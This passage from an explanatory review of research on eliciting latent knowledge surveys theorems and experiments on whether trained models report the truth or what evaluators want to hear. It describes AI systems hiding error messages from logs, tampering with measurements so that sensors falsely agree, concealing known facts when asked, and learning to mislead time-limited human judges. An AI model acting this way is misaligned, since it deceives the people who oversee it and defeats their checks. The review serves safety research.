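everywhere in S, but that the two sides differ in at least one situation outside it. A reward for the most probable true answer and a reward for agreeing with the evaluator then have the same optimal policies during training and different ones later. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

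In the paper's example, a human engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or incorrect, and every training label is right. An agent that has learned to recognize correct code and an agent that has learned to predict the engineer's labels both get a perfect score in training. They differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

Theorem 5.1 describes what every optimal agent does, while Theorem 5.2 shows only that a bad outcome remains possible, without giving its probability. Much also depends on the assumption of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Gradient descent might reliably find the direct translator for reasons nobody has discovered. That would not contradict the theorem, but the developers could not be certain of it in advance.

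According to the paper, the result applies to feedback that depends only on the agent's behavior. This condition would no longer hold if a developer could inspect the agent's internal computation and base rewards on it, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction.

Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that each question refers clearly to one of them. This excludes the counterexample to imitative generalization, in which the best model has no variable for the diamond. Because the assumption makes the problem easier, the theorem shows that an evaluator's limited view can cause failure even when no translation between variables is needed. The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the best policy changes with the environment and that the agent's answer affects only its reward.

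### Training procedures that favor the direct translator

In the second half of their report, Christiano and colleagues try to avoid the assumption of indifference. They add a penalty to the reporter's loss, chosen so that it should be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

A penalty on complexity may stop favoring the direct translator over the human simulator as predictors grow. The simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, whereas the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. But the human model stays the same size as predictors grow, while translation may become steadily more complicated, until simulating a person is simpler. Penalizing computation time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and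 the time this saves might grow with the predictor. They could not rule out that, on a hard enough dataset, the time saved would make the translator faster than the simulator.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter that waits for the final stages of the predictor's computation. This should favor the direct translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond, while the human simulator must wait to learn what the video will show. As a counterexample, the breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to always show a diamond, and then steals the real one only if the theft is sure to go unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, it is still uncertain whether a theft will happen, but it is certain that the evaluator won't believe in one. A reporter that answers "still there" at that point finishes sooner than one that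 waits for the truth, so the penalty favors the wrong reporter.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to its post *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. It gave prizes to proposals that survived all the counterexamples it had listed by then. The post describes the main families of proposals and gives new or old counterexamples to each.

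One family of training methods rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two worlds produce the same video and the diamond is safe in only one, the direct translator gives different answers in the two worlds, while the human simulator gives the same answer in both. But a bad reporter can earn this reward with answers that don't track what happened. It can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

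Another proposal is to penalize the reporter for sudden changes in its answers. Suppose a robber takes one second to raise a false screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe. The penalty would work only if small changes in the predictor's state correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, it could reverse a fact by inserting the word "not", and the direct translator's answers would then change suddenly too.

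### Taking the evaluator's beliefs into account

A developer who cannot give the evaluator a better view might still interpret the feedback better. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns to act in ways that people rate highly. It considers evaluators who see only part of what happens, and represents an evaluator's beliefs as B(s | o), the probability that the evaluator gives to a sequence of events s after observing o. In one example, the evaluator gives probability only to sequences that would have produced the observation. The blind spot then consists of different sequences that produce the same observation.

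In this example, an agent installs a driver on a computer and can add a command that hides error messages from the log. If the log is empty after the driver is installed, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid an error or none occurred. The model includes a probability that the evaluator suspects a hidden error.

Some invented scores show how this affects the feedback. Suppose an error is worth −5 and a run without errors 0, and the evaluator scores each log by its average value under B. A visible error scores −5. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides an error, the empty log scores 0.2 × (−5) = −1. An agent that has made an error therefore gains four points by hiding it. An agent that has made no errors loses a point if its log is empty, so it has a reason to fill the log with reassuring messages.

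*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers modelling what the evaluator believes. In the invented example, a developer who knows that the evaluator saw a 20% chance of a hidden error can treat the score of −1 as an average. If a run without errors is worth 0, a hidden error must be worth −1 / 0.2 = −5. The developer can therefore recover the evaluator's real opinion of hidden errors from a score that made them seem minor.

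The calculation is sensitive to the belief model. A developer who wrongly put the suspicion at 50% would conclude that a hidden error is worth only −2, and if the evaluator never suspected one, the score would contain no information about hidden errors. The calculation also recovers the evaluator's values, but the SmartVault's owner has always thought it bad to lose the diamond and lacks the knowledge that it is gone. A model of the owner's beliefs can identify cases in which the owner is likely to be fooled, but the fact that the diamond is gone has to come from another source.

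### What carries over to pretraining

Neither theorem is about pretraining, but the reasoning behind Theorem 5.1 suggests a parallel, though Friedl and colleagues do not prove it. In pretraining, what the writer wrote takes the place of the evaluator's verdict. Any large corpus of human writing contains learnable mistakes, such as the story about knuckles, so a model that predicts the corpus as well as possible must copy them in proportion to how often people make them.

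Mistakes in a corpus differ from writer to writer. In the knuckle example, the inequality that defines a learnable mistake holds for the ordinary writer but not for the expert. Persona conditioning uses this difference, which is missing when one evaluator provides all the labels.

Developers could create such a difference for the reporter by using several evaluators and showing the reporter who wrote each label. If the labels came from the operator and the colleague, the reporter could learn to answer as either, and the owner could ask for the operator's answer. This would apply persona conditioning to the SmartVault. The reporter would still be an evaluation simulator and would still miss the transistor attack if it answered as the operator would.

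Reasoning similar to that behind Theorem 5.2 also applies to models trained on experts' writing. Suppose that everything the experts in a corpus wrote is true. A model that has learned what experts would write then has the same loss as a model that has learned to write the truth whenever an expert is speaking. The two models differ only on questions that the experts would get wrong, and this corpus contains no such questions.

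## Experiments with known authors planted in the training text

Nobody has a full record of who wrote an ordinary training corpus or which writers were right. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the writers, as Andreas did for his encyclopedia. They can then test how the model continues a writer's text on a subject the writer never covered in training.

### What a network could learn from many people

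Networks could fit the same mixture of authors using very different computations. A network might contain a separate model of each writer and use the context only to choose among them. It might instead represent writers by their similarities, so that what it learns about one changes its predictions about similar writers. Or it might have one body of knowledge, larger than any single writer's, and also represent how each kind of writer departs from it. This last network would continue a text by someone who thinks the Earth is flat by drawing on correct geography and then applying that person's error.

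These are idealizations, and a real network may combine them, but they have different implications for truth on new topics. Suppose a corpus contains accurate medical articles by one doctor and nothing by her about law. A network with a separate model of each writer has no basis for predicting her legal opinions. A network that relies on similarities will predict accurate ones if other writers who resemble her are accurate about law. A network with shared knowledge has the correct legal answer available whichever writer it is imitating, even when its output is wrong.

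The hypotheses also differ on what further training can do. If the network has only separate models of people, further training can do little more than change which person it imitates. If it has shared knowledge, further training might teach it to leave out everyone's errors, which could make its answers better than any writer's.

### Truthful and untruthful agents in invented arithmetic

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that a model uses these features to infer whether a text is likely to be true. They call the character shared by such a group a persona. Under their hypothesis, a model can do this only if the truthful writers in its training text resemble each other.

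To test this, they invented arithmetic operators with two meanings each, one designated true and the other false. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each line of training text names an agent and then gives one of that agent's equations. A truthful agent uses the true meanings at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent at most 20%. The model was a transformer, the usual network design for language models, with only four layers.

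In the main test, agents A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three. Joshi and colleagues then checked the model's predictions for D, E, F and G on the remaining operator. When A and B were truthful and C was not, the model predicted true answers for G, who had been truthful on the other three operators, and false answers for D, who had been untruthful on those three.

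In a second version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The training text still contained true answers for every operator, but no group of agents was truthful in general. The model now predicted false answers for G, because the agent most similar to G used the false meaning of the fourth operator. In both versions, the model used the behavior of similar agents to predict an agent's answers, which a set of separate models would not do. But this produced true answers only when the same agents were truthful across operators.

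Joshi and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. One probe predicted whether the model's upcoming answer would be truthful. They trained it on half the operators and tested it on the rest. It was more accurate when the corpus had a group of truthful agents, and its results varied more when each agent was truthful about different operators.

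Two further probes predicted the true and the false answer from the model's activations just before it answered. For D, the least truthful of the new agents, they recovered the true answer 93% of the time and the false one 96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached 48% and 25%. The model apparently computed both answers and used the agent's name to choose between them, as the shared-knowledge hypothesis predicts.

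The text in this experiment is simpler than real text. Every line begins with the agent's name, whereas a language model usually has to infer the writer from the text. Joshi and colleagues also point out that they made the true and false answers equally easy to compute, and that real truthful writers don't agree on every fact.

### Fine-tuning that carries over to other topics

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a truthful persona in Alpaca, an early open assistant from Stanford, using questions from the TruthfulQA test of common misconceptions. A probe given only Alpaca's activations for the question predicted better than chance whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, peaked at about 65%. The probe performed at chance on the general instruction that preceded every question, so the signal came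 from the question. The researchers suggest that this signal reflects the question's style or a false assumption in it.

They then fine-tuned copies of Alpaca, which means training them further on a small dataset. Some copies learned truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, and others learned untruthful answers. Two control copies learned from ordinary question-and-answer collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They tested the copies on the remaining TruthfulQA questions, none of which could be answered with a fact from the training questions. The percentages of truthful answers were as follows.

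| Further training | TruthfulQA, graded by a model | TruthfulQA, graded by people | Other misconceptions, graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Neither control copy became more truthful, so practice at answering questions does not explain the improvement. Training on a quarter of the questions improved truthfulness about as much as training on all of them. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has rather than teaching it new answers.

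The model may also have simply learned to answer "no" more often. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. This habit should help less on the 83 questions from a different collection, shown in the last column of the table. Truthful training raised the score there by only five percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure, while untruthful training lowered it by more than 23 points. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that an untruthful persona carries over beyond TruthfulQA than that a truthful one does.

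### Text without names or styles

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, developed the persona hypothesis using training text without names or styles. Each training example contains two statements, such as one about a country's capital and one about a politician's nationality. With probability ρ, both statements are correct. Otherwise, a random answer replaces the correct one in each. The first statement is therefore the only clue to whether the second is correct.

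A network that recognizes a false first statement can avoid betting on the correct answer in the second. If there are very many possible answers, this lowers its loss on the second answer by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

measured in bits. When 80% of the examples are true, the saving is 0.72 bits. It reaches its maximum of one bit when half are true. Transformers with a single layer first memorized the facts, and then, over a longer period, learned to represent true and false statements differently enough for a linear probe to separate them. A network can therefore have a reason to represent truth even though nobody labels any text as true.

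This requires false statements to occur together. To check whether they do in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used articles in which annotators had labelled every mentioned event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels concern whether an event took place, so an accurate report that a meeting did not happen may count as false. The figures are therefore weak evidence that unreliable writers produce clusters of false claims. Ravfogel and colleagues found more direct evidence in pretrained models, where a false statement in the prompt biased the predictions that followed it.

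In the artificial text, the "true" answer is also the one that appears most often with a given subject. If most people who write about cracking knuckles repeat the claim that it causes arthritis, a network that learned this kind of truth would classify the claim as true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which answer a model prefers when the text gives no clue to its source. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once incorrectly in the same format. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave it 59.0%. When all the errors on one type of problem followed a single false rule, the model showed no preference for the correct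 solution, giving it 48.8%.

These percentages compare the correct solution with every error that the program could have generated. Earlier studies compared it with a single error, which makes the preference look much stronger because a model that can't predict which error will appear divides its probability among many. By that measure, the same model preferred the correct solution 87.4% of the time. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution once all the errors were counted.

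Krestnikov first thought that models preferred the truth because it was easier to compress than scattered errors, but withdrew this explanation after two experiments failed to support it. A further experiment, using models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, made the error accompanying each problem predictable, and the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. But a consistent falsehood doesn't always do as well as the truth. With one simple false rule of a different design, the correct solution still received 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

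### Learning more from sources with a good record

In the experiments so far, the context affects which answer the model gives. A source's record may also affect what the model retains from later training text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model.

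The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned the model on definitions, which said whom an alias referred to, and on questions and answers about the person actually behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Definitions with the first string always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second always contradicted them. The model could therefore learn that the first string marked a reliable source.

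The second stage of training used only definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. The model then answered questions about a new alias more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable string. The second-stage training did not reward this difference, and the questions did not contain the string. The difference was small but persisted over 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in three other families of language models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters.

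The effect disappeared when each string correctly marked definitions as true or false only half the time. There was also no effect when definitions named the person before the alias. The effect nearly disappeared when each training step used almost the whole dataset, though the model then learned less of everything. When the strings were correct 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions from the usually reliable source more than right ones from the usually unreliable source.

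Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no full explanation. They found that when a definition carries the reliable string, the changes to the network that help it predict the definition are more similar to those that help it answer the matching questions, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. But they could not explain why the model did better on definitions with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one when asked directly for the name behind an alias.

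Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got different results with more realistic documents. In *Believe It or Not*, they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents that supported one false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model often used the claim in related tasks and defended it in debate. The apparent credibility of the documents made little difference. The plausibility of the claim mattered much more, and claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to dislodge.

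The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because only Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on many examples of each source tested against the answers. Slocum and colleagues instead varied how trustworthy the documents looked. Still, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found their effect in artificial data, and the larger experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that looking credible makes little difference when thousands of documents repeat the same claim.

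Other recent studies examine sources that appear in the prompt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that process images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility. In one family, the range of these levels grew from 2.17 in a model with two billion parameters to 12.89 in one with 14 billion. Across seven models, the larger models' rankings of the brands were closer to human opinion.

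A model can recognize a reliable source without following it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record almost every time, but swapping the sources' records changed their choices by at most four percentage points. Other models that recognized the better source equally well were much more influenced by it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no tested model consistently followed the reliable source when two sources disagreed. Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often followed the last. With persona conditioning, a model may likewise recognize the expert but give someone else's answer.

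### Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition questions, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The team fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which made 96 "quirky" models.

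Changing "Bob" to "Alice" is enough to get the correct answer from these models. Mallen and colleagues tested whether the correct answer could also be found in the activations while the model was answering as Bob. They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe might learn to detect either one. The SmartVault's easy cases similarly fail to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. On Bob's prompts, the model's output and the correct answer can differ, so the test shows which one the probe detects.

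Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer. The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. In Bob's contexts, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in score between a probe that had learned Bob's errors and one that had learned the truth from Alice's prompts. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with a score of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

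In the later layers, some probes followed Bob's answer instead. This would fit a network that first works out the correct answer and then changes it for Bob, much as the shared-knowledge hypothesis describes. A probe's success therefore depends on the layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well on its training contexts as it did at its best layer. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers in Bob's contexts.

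Some methods were less robust than others. When the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, used many different wordings, average recovery on the hard questions fell from 63% to 41%. The best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%, but the methods without labels recovered almost nothing. The average recovery of Burns and colleagues' label-free method across the models also fell, from 54% to 15%, when it learned from Bob's prompts as well as Alice's.

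Another approach flags unusual cases without trying to recover the truth. Mallen and colleagues recorded the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new cases departed from that pattern. The method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, without having seen any examples of Bob. In the SmartVault, such a detector might warn the owner about a plan without showing where the diamond is.

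These models had just learned to answer as Alice on the same kinds of question, so representing the truth had recently been useful in their training. A reporter in the SmartVault has no source like Alice whose answers cover the hard cases. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, which may make them easier to separate from the truth than the judgements of an evaluator who reasons about everything they can see.

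Later researchers built models that conceal knowledge more actively. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact in their replies while denying that they knew it. One model replied as though it knew the user was female, but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective techniques for uncovering the secrets involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue, so changing the context was enough to reveal the fact. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows, instead of using an external probe.

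### Doing better than the people in the data

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test the calculation in which scattered errors cancel at low temperature. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess, whose records for ten months of 2023 contain about a billion games. They made three datasets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned from the written moves and final results, without being told the rules or which moves were good.

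At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, measured in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they were trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five points in some. This is what one would expect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but sometimes make serious mistakes, which differ from player to player.

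Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. They measured how much moves varied in common positions, and the variety decreased from the 1000 dataset to the 1500 one. This supports their explanation, but the measurement compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. They claim only that the models remove errors, and say the experiment gives no evidence of solutions a human expert could not find.

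Abreu and colleagues tested three ways a model could outperform its sources: cancelling out their errors, relying on whichever source knows the subject, and combining what different sources know. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partly correct versions of it, and generated paragraphs from each expert. When each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, GPT-2 trained on paragraphs from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

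In the second experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each expert different specialties. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts. Accuracy also rose when experts wrote more often about what they knew. They designed the experiment with shared misconceptions in mind, but by their description, each expert's errors were generated separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when most non-specialists write the same false answer.

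Combining knowledge was much harder. Abreu and colleagues asked a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 questions that required two facts known to different experts. The model knew nearly all the individual facts, and its training included 80,000 examples of combining two facts known to the same expert. It answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guess based on which words occur together. Expressing the individual facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

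Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step. This splits the question into parts, each of which some expert in the training text has answered.

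## Experiments with an evaluator who is known to be wrong or unable to see

The reporter in the SmartVault has no truthful author like Alice to learn from on the hard cases. Researchers can study this situation by training a model on labels or rewards with a known defect, then grading it against the correct answers. On questions the label source gets wrong, a model that copies the source will also be wrong, while one that relies on its prior knowledge will be right.

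### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the place of the human evaluator. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

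PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that reproduces the supervisor's answers exactly recovers none of it.

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

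| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful change to the training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student |
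| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were similar in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, helped the largest students most |
| Predicting which of ChatGPT's replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Next-token training on the same conversations beforehand added roughly 10 to 20 points |

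Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, so they had not simply learned to simulate the evaluator. The weakest results came from the task most like judging an AI system's behavior on people's behalf.

The students also copied some errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, which is possible only if they shared some of the mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers.

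One would expect this copying from the earlier comparison of losses. With unlimited data, the best student would predict all of the supervisor's errors, but a student trained on only a little of the data still relies mainly on what it learned in pretraining.

The confidence loss makes use of this by adding a term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, including those that contradict the label. Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their training labels. The method helped little or did some harm when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student.

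Another test used linear probes to examine what the student represents internally. A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model's final activations. The same kind of probe reached 78% after the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels, close to the 82% achieved by fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Training on faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. The probe still needed correct labels, so this method can't be used when nobody has them.

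Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a prompt that contained five examples labelled by the weak model. For the largest students, the prompt worked as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss usually beat both. They suspect these results make prompting look better than it is, because a prompt of examples encourages a model to predict some useful distribution of human text, and people had probably discussed many of these tasks in the pretraining data.

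### Errors that a student can predict

The weak model's mistakes are only one kind that a supervisor can make. In a simplified version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on one model's activations for science questions. The weak supervisor was given only some of the features that the student had, so the student could reproduce its labels perfectly. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels with some flipped at random, at the same error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels.

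They then combined the two, adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise, which means it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, the researchers used the original language tasks and added the weak model's verdict to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the weak model's labels by repeating the verdict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

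*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes this as an extreme version of a likely difference between the experiment and its intended application. The larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than the smaller ones did, but their pretraining on human text had not taught them to predict the mistakes of a small language model. The result may not hold for future models, which will probably predict people's mistakes very well and so be more like a student who can see the verdict in the prompt.

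A second difference is that people already knew how to do many of these tasks, so the student may have seen them done well in pretraining. To check whether the effect depends on this, Burns and colleagues used image models pretrained on unlabelled images. AlexNet, an older classifier, labelled 40,000 images with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier built on the stronger model's features reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so training on AlexNet's labels closed about 41% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%. A student can therefore do better than its supervisor without having seen correct labels, although the categories here were easy for people to recognize.

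*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also found that the pattern of errors matters. In its small reinforcement learning experiments, a program checked answers and accepted some wrong ones, and the researchers measured how much training changed the log-odds of the wrong answers. An eightfold change in the number of wrong answers accepted per question moved this measure by 1.3, while an eightfold change in how widely the same wrong answer was accepted across questions moved it by 3.0.

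*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification. According to the paper, the main limits come from the quality of the weak teacher and from training the student too long on the teacher's labels. For regression, where the model predicts a quantity, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student does better than its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. The guaranteed improvement is zero for a student that can copy its teacher perfectly, because the two then never disagree.

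### Training on easy cases only

The simplest plan for the SmartVault avoids wrong labels by training only on cases that people understand. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tests this idea on chess puzzles, which the website Lichess rates by how hard people find them. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct solutions to easy puzzles and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000. Fine-tuning improved the models' performance on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

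On the language tasks, large models that learned from easy examples often did well on the full test. Neither result distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator, because a model can fail a hard chess puzzle by not finding the best move. The reporter's problem arises when the model has the answer and people can be shown a false one.

### Sensors that agree falsely

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets designed with this problem in mind. Measurement tampering means making several measurements indicate a good outcome that has not occurred. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements, and a correct answer that the researchers withhold from the detection methods during training.

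In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. The untrusted part contains both real and fake positives. Every measurement is positive in both, but the outcome is good in a real positive and bad in a fake one. A detector's score is how often it ranks a real positive above a fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The dataset closest to the SmartVault consists of short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond object in a list called the vault, and a protector and a robber then run commands that can change the vault. Three measurements check whether anything in the vault is shiny enough, whether anything is hard enough, and whether the printed description of the vault includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a hard rock and rewrites both the function that reports shine and the one that prints the description. The robber then takes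 the diamond, and all three measurements are still positive.

The other datasets are less like a vault. In one, an AI system in a story must make a certain profit but may forge a bank's website instead. In another, a model rewrites a text according to a list of conditions, and the measurements are meant to detect the resulting changes. The last consists of programs and their test cases. For example, a function that doubles its first input passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but does not add its two inputs.

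In all four experiments, the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no model learned to tamper. The experiments therefore test only whether a model can recognize tampering by someone else.

Roger and colleagues started from models trained to predict the measurements and tried several ways of turning them into detectors:

- Fine-tuning on the trusted examples alone is the SmartVault's simplest strategy, and served as a baseline.
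- A probe for evidence of tampering learns to recognize untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict each other, on the theory that somebody tried to tamper and only partly succeeded.
- A "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look the least like trusted ones.
- Another method first removes from the activations the direction that predicts whether all the measurements are positive, and then trains a probe on the trusted examples.

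On the stories, some detectors based on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones. They had learned a feature from the easy cases that predicted the opposite on the hard cases. A model trained on the correct answers was nearly perfect, so a model of this kind could distinguish real successes from fake ones. The probe for evidence of tampering was the best method that didn't use those answers, but it scored far below that model.

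On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that no method came close to the ceiling, but in their summary table they list four that did. On the text-rewriting task, only the tampering and dirtiness probes did notably better than the baselines. On the programs with test cases, no method came close to the ceiling, and the simple baselines did better than the probes.

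The last result may be weak evidence about hidden knowledge. The underlying model predicted individual measurements with a score of 0.97 on the diamond programs but only 0.77 on the programs with test cases. A model that cannot reliably predict which tests a program will pass may not have computed whether the program is correct either. The SmartVault's predictor, by contrast, has to account for the tampering to predict the video.

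The most successful probe depended on failed attempts at tampering. In the SmartVault, an attempt would fail if the screen fooled the camera but a pressure sensor under the diamond still showed that it was gone. The owner would only need to know that the two instruments disagree, not what happened. This makes the method more promising than collecting more labels from people with the same blind spot. However, a system that tampers only when it is certain to fool every sensor would leave no failed attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues say that two of their datasets, the text-rewriting task and the programs with test cases, lack strong evidence of failed tampering, and that this makes them considerably less realistic.

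### People with three or ten minutes to judge

Burns et al. and Roger et al. replaced the human evaluator with a program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong et al. (2024) used people with limited time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually involves a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the language model's outputs during training.

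In the reading task, the language model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements.

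For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in outputs people approved | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | Wrong outputs people accepted, after |
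|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
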